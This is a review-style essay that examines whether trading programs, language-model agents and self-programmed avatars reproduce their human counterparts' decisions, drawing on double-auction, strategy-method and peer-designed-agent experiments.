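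People worked this out after a little practice. In the human session that Miller describes, they saved only one unit in the first period, and the price rose in the second season. In later periods they saved more, and once too many, which made the price fall. Efficiency was 92.6 percent in the first period and between 95 and 100 percent in the others.

Among the random traders, each buyer program tried to buy its most valuable units first. These were usually units for the second season, so the programs bought far too much in the first. In typical runs, the price averaged slightly above $2.00 in the first season and then dropped to $1.34 at the start of the second. Efficiency averaged 87.7 percent over 2,000 runs and could not improve with practice.

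A failure that people and programs share is harder to interpret. In longer versions of this experiment, inexperienced people also produced bubbles and crashes. Miller suggested that novices in a confusing market may behave somewhat like random traders. They may equally be making plans that turn out badly, and the bubble would look much the same on a price chart in both cases.

### When people trade against programs

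In 2001, a team at IBM had people and programs trade in the same double auction. The programs, which used the ZIP strategy and a version of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's, consistently earned more than the people. The result made headlines, but not many researchers followed it up. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review published by the UK government, found very little literature on markets where people and programs trade together.

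De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment about ten years later with six people and six programs in each session. They ran nine sessions, three for each of three program strategies. The people had no professional experience of electronic trading and received a bonus if they finished first or second. Depending on the program's strategy, the programs earned on average 101 to 108 percent of what they would have earned at equilibrium prices, while the people earned 87 to 94 percent. De Luca and Cliff took this as evidence that the programs had exploited human errors.

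Each person had a counterpart among the programs with the same private values. Peng and colleagues paired people with programs in the same way and called the programs "clones". The pairing makes the comparison of profits fair, since neither member of a pair has better units to trade. It does not test whether the program trades like the person, because the two were matched only on their private values. Nobody had fitted the program to the person's strategy, and nobody counted how often the two made the same choice.

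A large difference in profit suggests that two traders behave differently. A program that profits from people's mistakes but seldom makes them itself is a poor copy of those people. Similar profits are much weaker evidence that two traders behave alike, because a patient seller who makes a few sales at a large profit can earn as much as an impatient one who makes many at a small profit.

Peng and colleagues found an example of this, or something close to it, in experiments with 746 students at Wuhan University. One version of the ZIP program acted about once a second and another about every five seconds. The slow programs performed about as well as people, and better in some markets. But in Peng and colleagues' example session from these markets, people mostly traded with each other at the start of each period, at prices noticeably below equilibrium, while trades between people and programs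 were spread more evenly over the rest of the period. Comparing only total earnings would miss this difference in timing.

The same experiments suggest that whether a program does better than people depends on the market as well as the program. In balanced markets, with equal numbers of people and programs on each side, the fast ZIP buyers earned more than human buyers, but the fast sellers did not clearly beat human sellers. Peng and colleagues therefore call their result only a partial replication of IBM's. In markets with one or two sellers, the fast programs did very badly as sellers. They should have been able to charge high prices, but they conceded too quickly and captured hardly any of the gains. They used the same pricing rule in every market. An investor who chose a trading program because it had once beaten people would learn little from that result about how it would act in a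 different market, and nothing about whether it would make the same choices as the investor.

### Language models in Smith's market

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might copy people better than ZIP traders do. Jia and Yuan (2024) tried an early version of this idea in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, using ChatGPT-4.0 in a double auction modelled on Smith's, but the market did not converge to equilibrium. Their software only recorded the prices the models posted and matched any bid and ask that crossed, so the models had less to react to than Smith's participants did.

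Struski and colleagues built a more realistic market, in which each new bid or ask had to improve on the standing one and a trade occurred as soon as the two met. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers with private values from $0.75 to $3.25. At equilibrium, six units would trade in each round at a price of $2.00. They ran the market ten times, with five rounds per run, for each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies have since released newer generations, so the results describe recent but not current models.

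The table shows how far prices were typically from equilibrium, as a percentage of the equilibrium price. The first column is from Smith's 1962 classroom experiment.

| Round | Smith's participants | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 28.1 |

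Only GPT-5.4 mini reproduced the human pattern of a fairly steady decline, but its prices in the last round were still about as far from equilibrium as those of Smith's participants in the first. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model came closest to people. They noted that another group had also found that larger models traded less like humans, but cautioned that they had not designed their experiment to measure the effect of size.

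Differences in method limit what can be concluded from the gap between people and models. Smith's column comes from one group of participants, while each of the others is an average of ten runs. Smith's traders could call out a price whenever they liked, whereas the software chose a model at random to act next and ended a round after at most 300 turns. This limit mattered for GPT-5.4, whose agents often improved a price by a single cent and ran out of turns before they could trade. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback.

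Still, the pattern in the table is fairly strong evidence against using these models, without modification, as stand-ins for Smith's participants. A market of faithful copies should have reproduced something like the human decline in more than one of the three cases. The results also cast doubt on efficiency as a measure of human likeness, because by that measure traders who choose prices at random would count as more human than any of these models. GPT-5.4 mini reached 91 percent efficiency in its best round, and the other two models never exceeded 83 percent. Rawat's random traders did better than all three, though in a different market.

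Different kinds of trading can also produce almost the same efficiency. GPT-5.4 reached 67 percent in its fifth round, with an average of 3.5 trades, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66 percent in its third, with an average of 3.9. But Gemini's agents would on average close a gap of about 50 cents between bid and ask to get a deal, whereas GPT-5.4's mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared.

GPT-5.4 mini lost efficiency in yet another way. In Smith's market, the sixth unit adds nothing to total profit because its buyer and seller both value it at $2.00, so five trades between the right buyers and sellers would achieve 100 percent efficiency. GPT-5.4 mini's markets averaged 5.5 trades in the first round but only 79 percent efficiency, so much of the loss must have come from units going to the wrong buyers or coming from the wrong sellers. Its buyers and sellers also behaved differently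 from each other. More than 90 percent of sellers' improvements to the standing ask were one cent, while nearly 40 percent of buyers' improvements to the standing bid were more than 25 cents. Smith's design is symmetrical, so different incentives cannot explain this.

Experiments with simulated stock markets raise the same problem, even though language models can make these markets quite lifelike. Lopez-Lira (2025) instructed models to act as particular kinds of trader, such as value investors, who look for underpriced shares, or momentum traders, who follow trends. The models followed their instructions, and the resulting markets had bubbles and other features of real financial markets. That makes the models useful for simulations. But the strategies came from the experimenter's prompts, so the lifelike markets are no evidence that the models would trade as people do without those instructions.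 *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an asset market known for producing bubbles among human participants, and told the traders the asset's fundamental value. The models mostly traded near that value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. This is a better result than the human one by the usual standards of a market, but it makes the models poor copies of the people.

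Averages can hide very odd individual choices. In the first round of Struski and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's agents traded at an average of exactly $2.00, the equilibrium price, while Smith's participants had averaged $1.80. But after one side of the market had made the opening offer, the first GPT-5.4 agent to reply from the other side almost always posted its own private value. For example, a buyer who could pay at most $2.50 would start by bidding $2.50, which left it no profit if a seller accepted, although it could have bid less and raised its bid later. Very few people who wanted to make money would open that way, so a tester who had put the agent in one person's place would have seen the difference in its first bid.

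## Avatars that traders programmed to act as themselves

The Santa Fe entrants wrote programs to win prize money, whereas Daniel and colleagues wanted programs that would preserve how the people who wrote them traded. Simulated stock markets could by then reproduce many general features of real ones, but researchers had to invent the simulated traders because reliable data on how real people decide was scarce. Daniel and colleagues therefore let people program their own simulated traders.

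### The experiments in Lyon and Turin

The experiment took place twice, at a summer school in Lyon in July 2004 and at a winter seminar in Turin in January 2005. Seven people took part each time. The participants included professional traders, economists, physicists, psychologists and computer scientists.

The market ran on a simulation platform called NatLab. Agents could post a bid or an ask at any moment, or trade immediately at the best price available, whereas the Santa Fe market alternated between bidding and trading steps. The NatLab agents also had no private values, unlike those in the Santa Fe market. Each agent divided its wealth between cash and a single stock. The stock paid no dividend and cash earned no interest, so an agent could get richer only by buying and selling at good prices.

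Every participant wrote an avatar in C++, with extensive help from a computer scientist, and could make it as simple or complex as they liked. The software then created a family of agents from each avatar by varying the numbers in its rules. In the typical run that the paper presents, seven avatars produced 1,000 agents each, and the agents made more than 350,000 transactions. Daniel and colleagues wanted large families partly to have a realistic number of traders and partly to measure how well each strategy did on average.

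A run took about ten minutes of computing time and could represent years of trading. Afterwards the participants saw how the price had moved, how much cash and stock the agents held, and the code of every avatar. The organisers asked them to explain their strategies to the group. Then the participants revised their avatars for the next run.

Although the purpose was to capture how people trade, the organisers ran the experiment as a competition in which the family with the highest average wealth did best. Some avatars followed trends, one traded at random, and one used a neural network. The professional traders stood out for their creativity and for quickly spotting weaknesses in other people's strategies. Some participants also teamed up against the leader, either by copying and modifying the leading strategy or by designing a new one to beat it.

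### What the owners confirmed

Daniel and colleagues proposed comparing the avatars' actions with their owners' actions, but they reported only the owners' confirmation that the avatars acted as they would. Some of the participants who confirmed this had no particular skill with computers or markets. Daniel and colleagues did not say how many participants confirmed it or how they asked them.

The paper also doesn't describe any session in which participants traded by hand on NatLab, so owners who approved of their avatars could compare them only with an idea of how they would have traded in that market. Elsewhere, Daniel and colleagues say more cautiously that an avatar reproduces its owner's "initial intended behaviour". An owner who meant the avatar to sell after a fall in price will notice if it buys, and several participants did have trouble coding their strategies at first. The owners'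 approval is therefore decent evidence that the code had no serious mistakes left, but it is not evidence of much more.

Using families of agents creates another difficulty. Suppose the buyer from the earlier example, who accepts an ask up to 5 above the average of the last three prices, had written an avatar. Her family of agents might include some that accept asks up to 2, 5 or 9 above the average. If the average is 210 and a seller asks 216, she and the first two agents wait, while the third buys. A tester would have to decide in advance which agent represents her, because with 1,000 agents to choose from afterwards, one would probably match her record fairly well whatever she did.

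Daniel and colleagues knew that a direct comparison was missing. They suggested a "double experiment" in which people and their own avatars would trade in the same type of market, but left it for future work. No known follow-up has carried it out. The academic database Scopus lists one citation of the version that Daniel and colleagues published in 2006, so few researchers seem to have taken up the idea.

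Nobody can trade by hand in a market where years pass in ten minutes, so the double experiment would have needed some changes to the method. The organisers could have slowed the market down. More simply, they could have replayed a finished run, paused it at, say, 50 moments, and asked the avatar's owner what to do next without showing what the avatar did. Seven owners would have made 350 decisions in an afternoon or two.

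### What an avatar leaves out

Some participants never produced a working avatar. Daniel and colleagues mention professional economists and successful traders who could not express their system in a form a computer could use. They give the example of "buy low, sell high", which is incomplete because it doesn't specify which prices are low. Since these traders were successful, they must have had some way of making each decision. People who trade mainly by intuition are the most likely to drop out at this stage, so the approval of those who remain probably makes the method look better than it is.

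Daniel and colleagues acknowledged that the avatars that did work also lacked intuition. They expected avatars to sometimes face situations their owners had not foreseen, and saw an advantage in this, because an avatar's failure would signal that something new had happened in the market. That may be useful for studying markets, but it means the avatar is least reliable as a replica in situations where its owner would stop and think.

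Competition caused a different problem by changing the strategies that the experiment was supposed to record. Daniel and colleagues report that owners needed only a couple of runs to get an avatar to do what they intended, but then kept changing their strategies to win. Even experienced professionals said they had gained new insights into their own thinking. A participant who copied the leader's code and modified it may have ended up with a better replica of the leader than of themselves, unless they would now trade that way by hand too. The neural network may have been an even worse replica of its owner, who presumably did not trade by multiplying weights and might not have been able to predict what the program would do.

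Daniel and colleagues nevertheless claimed that their method lets researchers study decisions without relying on ambiguous records of behaviour or subjective introspection. They are right that it avoids the ambiguity. Seller 1's responses to bids fitted two different rules, but if she had written a program, a researcher could have read which rule it used and run it in any situation.

The claim about introspection is less convincing. Daniel and colleagues argued that they were asking traders for instructions, not for reports about states of mind. An instruction such as "sell after three falls in a row" cannot be false, but an avatar that follows it is a faithful replica only if the trader would also sell after three falls in a row. The trader can get the rule only by thinking about how they trade or by making something up. Checking whether they got it right requires a record of their behaviour,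 which is one of the two things the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Stated plans and live choices

Experimental economists have much more evidence on whether people do what they say they would do. In 1967 Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method. He had previously asked participants to write down a reason for every decision they made during a game. Now they first played the game to get used to it, then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. The avatars' owners did something similar, but without playing by hand first.

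Most later experiments use a simpler version, in which people state in advance what they would do in each situation that might arise. This produces data on situations that rarely occur. In one game, only 5 of 66 first players made a move that left the second player with a decision. Live play would therefore have produced only 5 decisions, while asking every second player in advance produced 66.

Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons between such plans and live choices. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. This is reassuring for economists who study average behaviour but less helpful for judging replicas, because most of the studies compared one group's plans with another group's choices, and two groups can match on average even if hardly anyone's plan matches their own behaviour.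 A similar pattern appeared in an experiment by Seale and Rapoport, in which players decided whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of firms. About as many players entered under either method, but individuals differed in whether they had a clear cutoff for entering.

A few experiments compared the same person's plans and choices. One, by Rapoport and Fuller, used a simple double auction in which one buyer and one seller each submitted a single sealed price. Participants first traded for 25 rounds and then listed the price they would submit for each of 25 possible private values. Their lists resembled their earlier behaviour but were more orderly. A buyer should not bid less for a unit that is worth more to her, and participants broke this rule less often in their lists than in live trading, so an avatar based on such a list would behave more consistently than its owner.

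The closest agreement comes from Sonnemans's *Decision and Strategies in a Sequential Search Experiment*. Participants had an article to sell to a computer and could pay for further bids until they decided to take the best one so far. In each of 20 periods they first decided by hand, and then a strategy they had written made its own decisions on the same sequence of bids. According to Brandts and Charness, the two agreed in 91.8 percent of cases. The task was easy to put into a rule, though, and the participants had practised writing strategies extensively before the test. Some of them may have been following their written strategies when they decided by hand, in which case a match would show that they can stick to a plan, but not that they can describe what they would have done without one.

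Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *A strategy experiment in dynamic asset pricing*, had participants write strategies for predicting an asset's price and revise them over several weeks. In a final session, the participants' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with those of their strategies. Of the studies in this survey, this one comes closest to a financial market. But the correlation doesn't measure how often participants and their strategies agreed. A strategy that always predicted a price 10 higher than its author did would correlate perfectly with the author's predictions, yet it might buy when the author would sell.

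### Where plans and choices come apart

The survey's clearest warning is that, in all five studies that allowed the comparison, people punished or rejected unfair behaviour more often when they faced it than when they planned for it. In an earlier experiment, Brandts and Charness let players pay to punish a partner who had acted unfavourably. If the partner had lied about it beforehand, 28 percent chose punishment in advance and 56 percent chose it on the spot. If the partner had been honest, the figures were 12 and 27 percent. The advance choices correctly showed that lying makes punishment more likely, but understated how often players would punish. A trader may similarly fail to foresee how they will react after losing money to a rival.

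People can also plan to be harsher than they turn out to be. Offerman and colleagues gave participants in a cooperation game the chance to adopt a recommended strategy that never forgives a player who fails to cooperate. Without the recommendation, 3 of 31 live choices contradicted the participant's stated strategy, compared with 8 of 30 with it, mostly because people relented and cooperated. An avatar's owner who copies a successful strategy from somebody else's code might also depart from it if they had to carry it out themselves.

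One reason for such differences is that people may value a plan for its own sake. In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger point out that the two methods are equivalent only if people care about nothing but money. They found that decisions can differ significantly when a choice in one situation affects how people feel about another.

Mistakes are another reason. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment in which more than 8,000 participants played two simple games. People were about as likely to reward cooperation or reject an unfair offer whether they planned their choices ahead or responded during play. But when they planned ahead, they were less likely to reject a fair offer or reward a player who had failed to cooperate, which the researchers interpreted as fewer mistakes. If they are right, planned choices may be a better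 guide to what people want, though a worse guide to what they do. An avatar that leaves out its owner's mistakes will disagree with the owner every time one occurs.

Writing a program gives people still more time to think. *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* (Mitzkewitz, 2018) reprints a study that Mitzkewitz ran with Selten and Gerald Uhlich at the University of Bonn in 1987. Twenty-four economics students played a game between two firms that each choose how much to produce. The more the firms produce in total, the lower the price, so both earn more if both limit their output. The students played three games of 20 periods by hand. Then they wrote programs to play for them and revised these over three tournaments, knowing that their grades would depend strongly on the final profits.

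At first the programs earned less than the students had in their last games by hand, perhaps because the students had not yet managed to put their intuition into code. By the end, the programs were much more cooperative. In 983 of the 1,012 games of the final tournament, both firms did better than they would have in the equilibrium without cooperation, compared with 8 of the 12 games in the last round by hand. Mitzkewitz and his colleagues thought that the students would have played much like their programs if they had gained as much experience by hand. This is plausible but untested, because the students did not go back to playing by hand.

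The programs were still easy to tell from the people who wrote them because most of the final versions calculated quantities with decimals, while people at the keyboard mostly chose whole numbers. One student submitted a reasonable written description of a strategy with a program that did something completely different, apparently to save the effort of coding it. The researchers caught the mismatch because they could read both the description and the program.

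### Mistaken beliefs about one's own choices

People may also be honestly wrong about their own rule. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot say correctly what influenced their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have had any effect.

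A shopper in this study who wrote an avatar would presumably have it compare the knit or feel of the stockings. Because the four pairs were identical, that comparison would not favour the one on the right. A program that always took the pair on the right would match shoppers' choices more often, but the shopper would reject it as a ridiculous caricature, so in a case like this the owner's confirmation favours the wrong program.

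The stockings are an extreme example, because there was no good reason to prefer any pair. A professional who has followed a written trading method for years should be able to describe it much better than a shopper can explain a single choice. In Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, participants repeatedly chose one of four mobile phones and then turned their way of choosing into a formal rule. The rules predicted 73 percent of their choices in one experiment and 67 percent in another. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so the participants knew a good deal about how they chose. Still, they departed from their rules in more than a quarter of cases, even though the task was much simpler than trading shares.

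### Trading by hand with a robot alongside

Nobody seems to have run the double experiment, but in some experiments people could trade both by hand and through a program. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues gave participants simple ready-made robots and let them trade by hand at the same time. The researchers likened choosing a robot to the strategy method, because both require people to think ahead about what others might do, so they expected robots to bring prices closer to the asset's true value.

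The 137 participants were recruited from two Australian universities and mostly traded in groups of eight. They traded a stock over 15 periods. After each period the stock paid a random dividend that averaged $0.50 in experimental money, and after the last dividend it was worthless. Its fundamental value was therefore $7.50 at the start and fell by $0.50 per period. Participants in such experiments regularly produce bubbles even though they know all this.

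Participants could choose between two types of robot. A "maker" kept a bid or an ask in the market at a price the participant had set. A "taker" posted no offers and waited until someone else offered a good enough price, somewhat like Kaplan's program in the Santa Fe tournament. In seven sessions, participants could stop a robot whenever they wanted. In three, a robot had to keep running until the end of the period. In another three, participants also paid a penalty if they did not launch a robot in time. Four further sessions had no robots.

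The robots did not prevent bubbles. In all versions, prices started too low, rose above the fundamental value around the fifth period, and stayed much too high until near the end. Prices were on average $1.79 away from the fundamental value without robots and between $1.61 and $2.09 away with them, depending on the version. None of the differences was statistically significant. The gap between the best bid and the best ask was wider in the robot sessions for roughly the first ten periods. Sudden jumps and crashes in the first period were also more frequent with robots, but in a closer analysis the increase was significant only where participants had to use one.

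*For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports a much more favourable result with different robots. In this experiment, traders gained by exchanging shares until everyone held the same number. Each robot continuously calculated what another share was worth to its owner and never made a trade that would leave the owner worse off. Participants achieved 55 percent of the possible gains when they could trade only by hand, and 84 percent when they could also use robots. The third of participants who did worst by hand improved the most, from 5 to 74 percent. This improvement depended on the robots being poor copies of their owners, because a faithful avatar of someone who achieves 5 percent of the possible gains would have made the same bad trades.

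The robots in the 2024 experiment had no such built-in knowledge. Participants who launched more robots earned more, after allowing for the number of orders they submitted, but those who left a larger share of their orders to robots earned less. Asparouhova and colleagues concluded that combining robots with trading by hand worked best. They also considered that people who know when to use a robot may be better traders in general. Because they did not assign participants to a particular mix of robot and manual trading, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

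Nobody asked these participants to make a robot that traded as they would, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a robot is possible. It does give some indication of how long people stay content with a rule they have chosen. In the sessions where participants could stop their robots, groups launched an average of 11.2 per period and stopped 9.4, usually without starting a different one. Participants may have stopped some robots because they had already done all that was wanted. But in the first of these sessions, participants launched 35 robots in the opening period and stopped many of them very quickly, while prices swung widely. The avatars' owners in Lyon and Turin could not stop an avatar that began to trade in a way they disliked, and had to wait until the run was over to change it.

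## Comparing people with their own programs, decision by decision

Nobody counted how often the avatars and their owners agreed. Chalamish and colleagues made such a count in 2008, in games much simpler than a market. Their 41 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel each wrote one program per game, 164 in all. Researchers now call such programs peer-designed agents. The people who write them can code but are not experts in the task, and the programs are meant to act as people do rather than play perfectly.

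### Four games, first by hand

In blackjack, a player starts with two cards and keeps deciding whether to take another or stop, trying to get a total closer to 21 than the dealer's without going over. The software dealt from the same deck until it ran out, so a player who remembered earlier cards could estimate the odds more accurately.

In the search game, players visited shops to buy a television before a deadline. They knew the average price and how much prices varied, but had to visit a shop to learn its price. Each visit took time, which the game counted as lost wages. Players could go back to the cheapest shop they had seen.

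The player started the betting game with $100 and had up to ten rounds. In each round, the player could bet any part of the money, with a 60 percent chance of winning the amount bet and a 40 percent chance of losing it.

The last game took place in a car park with 455 spaces, where other cars came and went and the player could see only the nearby part. Each student first stated how much they cared about the time spent searching, the walk to the door and the distance to the car exit.

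The students practised until they felt sure of the rules and their own strategy. Then they played at least 20 sessions of each game while the software logged every action. They learned only afterwards that they would have to write programs, so they had no reason to simplify their play to make it easier to code. When the researchers asked later, 11 percent said they would have played differently if they had known.

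For the 27 students who had to copy themselves, the grade depended on how closely the program matched their recorded play. For the other 14, it depended on the program's score in the game. Nobody could look at the logs while programming.

### How the replay worked

Chalamish and colleagues used a replay test, which puts the agent at each decision point the person faced, regardless of what the agent chose earlier. In a free-run test, the agent's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later.

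Suppose a student in the betting game has $100 and bets $5, her program bets $75, and both win. In a free run, the program would start the second round with $175 and the student with $105, so their next bets would not be comparable. In the replay, the researchers recorded the mismatch and then made the program bet $5, so that it also had $105 in the second round. They did the same in the car park. If the student had turned right and the program chose left, the program had to turn right before making its next choice.

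Because of the 20 percent tolerance for bets, a program that always bet $2 too much would miss when the student bet $5 and match when she bet $50.

In blackjack and the search game, the program was given the same cards or prices as the student but made its own moves. Suppose a student took three cards and then stopped, while the program stopped after one card. The first card and the final stop would count as matches and the other two cards as mismatches, for a score of two out of four. Chalamish and colleagues reasoned that a program that stops early would certainly have stopped at the later point too. This is usually right, but not always, because an ace can count as 1 or 11. An ace and a seven make 18, but drawing a four changes the total to 12. A program that stops at 18 may well take another card at 12.

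A replay is the fairest way to compare single decisions, but it can overstate how well a program could stand in for its author. In the car park, the researchers put the program back on the student's route after every wrong turn. If a program matches 77 percent of moves and its errors are independent, it has only about a 7 percent chance of matching ten moves in a row. Without these corrections, it might soon reach a part of the car park its author never visited.

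### Copying oneself and playing to win

The table shows the average agreement rates, based on the first 20 sessions that each student played.

| Game | Authors told to copy themselves | Authors told to maximise the score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Price search | 0.70 | 0.69 | No |
| Repeated betting | 0.52 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Parking | 0.77 | 0.82 | Yes, in favour of the score-maximisers |

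Across the four games, the students who tried to copy themselves averaged 69 percent agreement with their own programs, and Chalamish and colleagues concluded that people can reproduce their own strategies reasonably well in games of this kind. This conclusion is much less impressive when the second column is taken into account. In blackjack and price search, the agreement rate barely distinguishes students who tried to copy themselves from students who tried to win. In parking, the students who tried to win had the higher rate, so a tester who took a higher rate as a sign of copying would be wrong.

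One reason is that the students had also been trying to do well when they played by hand. Someone who writes a program to win at blackjack will probably write down what they already consider good play. The two groups used similar ideas in their programs, such as stopping at a fixed total or parking in the first free space. How often each idea appeared in one group correlated with how often it appeared in the other, with coefficients from 0.79 to 0.88 depending on the game.

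The students who wanted high scores did not play perfectly either. In the betting game, the strategy with the highest expected winnings is to bet everything in every round, because each bet is favourable. Few programs did this, and most of those written to maximise the score could never bet all their money. Students avoided this strategy because a player who always bets everything has a 0.6 percent chance of finishing with $102,400 and otherwise finishes with nothing. A program that played this way would probably have been much easier to distinguish from its author than the programs the students wrote.

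A score of 0.78 in blackjack is therefore weak evidence that the program captures anything particular to its author, though the experiment doesn't show that the copies were bad. Replaying each program on the other students' sessions would have been a better check. If one student's program matched another student's choices as often as its author's, the score would reflect how people play blackjack more than how that author plays. Chalamish and colleagues had the logs for this comparison but did not report one. They also didn't adjust the scores for chance matches or for how often students would have repeated their own choices.

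They attributed the parking result to a few very poor copies. Four of the 27 programs scored below 0.5, and the published averages imply that these four averaged about 0.31. Excluding them raises the copies' average from 0.77 to 0.85, and applying the same cut-off to both groups removes most of the difference. Although this explains the result, the four failures should still count, because the experiment was meant to measure how often people fail to copy themselves, and a person who wants a program to act for them can't know in advance whether theirs will be a good copy.

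The two significant differences are also less certain than they look. Chalamish and colleagues reported p-values below 0.001 for betting and below 0.005 for parking, but scores varied too much among the 27 copies for average gaps of 11 and 5 points to reach these levels if each student counted once. The researchers probably treated every session as a separate observation, although all of a student's sessions test the same program. There is therefore little firm evidence, in any of the four games, that trying to copy yourself produces a closer match than trying to win.

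The average is especially misleading in the betting game. Twelve of the 27 copies scored at least 0.5, averaging 0.77. The other 15 averaged about 0.32, so the overall figure of 0.52 describes hardly any of them. Some students evidently had a betting rule they could write down, while others had no rule, had one they couldn't describe, or often miscalculated when applying theirs by hand.

### Who makes a good copy

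A tester may not be able to select people who are generally good at copying themselves, because Chalamish and colleagues found no such group. They ranked the 27 copies in each game and checked how the students who wrote the five best ranked in the other three games. Those students' average rank was between 12 and 16, depending on the game, and students picked at random would be expected to average 14.

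Students were also poor at predicting how closely their programs would agree with their own choices. The correlation between predicted and counted agreement was 0.27 in blackjack and between −0.10 and 0.06 in the other games. About ten students per game said that their strategy had not been fully formed when the recorded sessions began, but their programs were not consistently worse. These results are a problem for the avatar experiment, which relied on the owners' own reports.

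Looking at the records was more useful. The researchers offered the 27 students logs of their own play and their programs' play, and let them submit a revised program. The students who submitted one had started with slightly worse programs than the rest.

| Game | Students who revised | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 7 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Price search | 13 | 0.658 | 0.659 |
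| Repeated betting | 16 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Parking | 7 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The gains in betting and parking were statistically significant, but the researchers scored the revised programs on the same sessions the students had just studied. They checked the code and ruled out stored answers, but a general rule can also fit 20 old sessions better than it would fit new ones. A student who noticed that she usually bet a quarter of her money in those sessions could set her program to do so, whether or not she would keep betting that way. Testing on new sessions would have shown how much of the gain was real. The parking programs that students had written to maximise their score still matched their authors better, even with the revised programs included.

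Later work used these programs in simulations. Chalamish, Sarne and Lin (2012) combined the evidence from the four games with a large simulation that used 34 programs, each written by a different person. *Enhancing parking simulations using peer designed agents* (2013) also used 34 parking strategies and concluded that the programs reliably captured what their designers do in real life. That conclusion needs a comparison group more for parking than for the other games, because in 2008 the programs of students who had not tried to copy themselves matched those students better than the programs of students who had.

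### Writing the program changes the writer

All of this assumes that a person's strategy stays the same while they write it down as a program. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014) tested this assumption in *Can Agent Development Affect Developer's Strategy?*, using a game that people are known to play badly.

The player sees three doors on a screen. Each click on the current door earns a random number of points, but switching to another door uses up a click and earns nothing. A door the player ignores shrinks with every click and eventually disappears. The player gets 50 clicks to explore, which don't count toward the score, and then 50 that do. All three doors give an average of 6 points per click, so the best plan for the second half is to stay with one door. Someone who switches ten times can expect about 240 points instead of 300. People switch anyway, apparently because they don't like to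 lose an option, even one they have no use for.

The participants were computer science students who had practised until they had a good sense of their strategy. The researchers then randomly assigned 31 of them to play by hand only. The other 48 first wrote a program to play on their behalf, without being able to run it to see how well it did, and then played by hand. In the second half, 65 percent of the students who had written a program never switched doors, compared with 32 percent of those who had not.

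The programs performed about as well as the people who had just written them, and significantly better than the students who had only played. Elmalech and colleagues concluded that the change happened during the programming. If so, a program can closely reproduce how its author makes decisions on the day she finishes it, but not how she made them a week earlier.

The order of events therefore matters. Chalamish and colleagues recorded their students' play before the programming, so any change of this kind would have lowered the agreement rate. In Sonnemans's search experiment, participants practiced writing strategies first, which may have raised the agreement. A tester who wants a high score could record the author's play after the programming. That is legitimate if the author has learned to play better and wants a program that does the same, but not if the program is supposed to show how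 people behave when nobody has asked them to write programs.

The doors experiment has two limitations as evidence about copying. The two groups had different students, so it shows a difference between groups but doesn't show any individual switching strategies. The researchers also asked for a program that would play on the student's behalf, not for a faithful copy, and paid students according to their points. A student trying to make a faithful copy might have been more careful to keep her bad habits.

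In a second experiment, reported in *Peer Designed Agents* (Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, 2014), 36 students played a game by hand, wrote a program for it and then played again. They had to choose where to cross a perimeter patrolled by robots. The place where they were least likely to be caught was hard to work out because the robots turned around at random. In ten of the game's twelve versions, the students' results after programming differed significantly from their results before, and in nearly all versions they were better. But no group played twice without writing a program in between, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The doors experiment had such a comparison group but no earlier record of the same people. Since the two experiments have different weaknesses and found effects in the same direction, the effect is probably real, though its size in other tasks is unknown.

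Elmalech and colleagues tested whether people also improve when they only put their strategy into words. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half described their strategy for the doors game before playing, and the rest just played. The description made no significant difference to their scores, how often they switched or when they stopped switching. *Agent development as a strategy shaper* (2016), a longer account covering two very different tasks, also attributes the improvement to designing and programming the strategy, not to expressing it.

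That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it. Most of the people on Mechanical Turk were not programmers, as Elmalech and colleagues acknowledged, and computer science students might also have benefited from describing their strategies. Asking a third group, made up of students, to describe their strategies would have answered the question.

Code might have a stronger effect because a program has to specify what happens at every click, whereas a written description can stay vague. In *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People*, Mash, Lin and Sarne (2014) asked people on Mechanical Turk to describe their strategies in three games so that a programmer could code them. Only 46 percent of the descriptions were precise enough in blackjack, 38 percent in a shopping game and 19 percent in a game about when to take a growing pot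 of money. One blackjack player planned to stop when the total was "close" to 21. A player who has to replace "close" with a number must think about which number is best, and may end up with a different rule from the one she had been following.

### When only the groups match

Most other studies of peer-designed agents compared a group of programs with a group of people, without pairing any program with its author. Comparing groups is a different test, even when both groups come from the same classroom.

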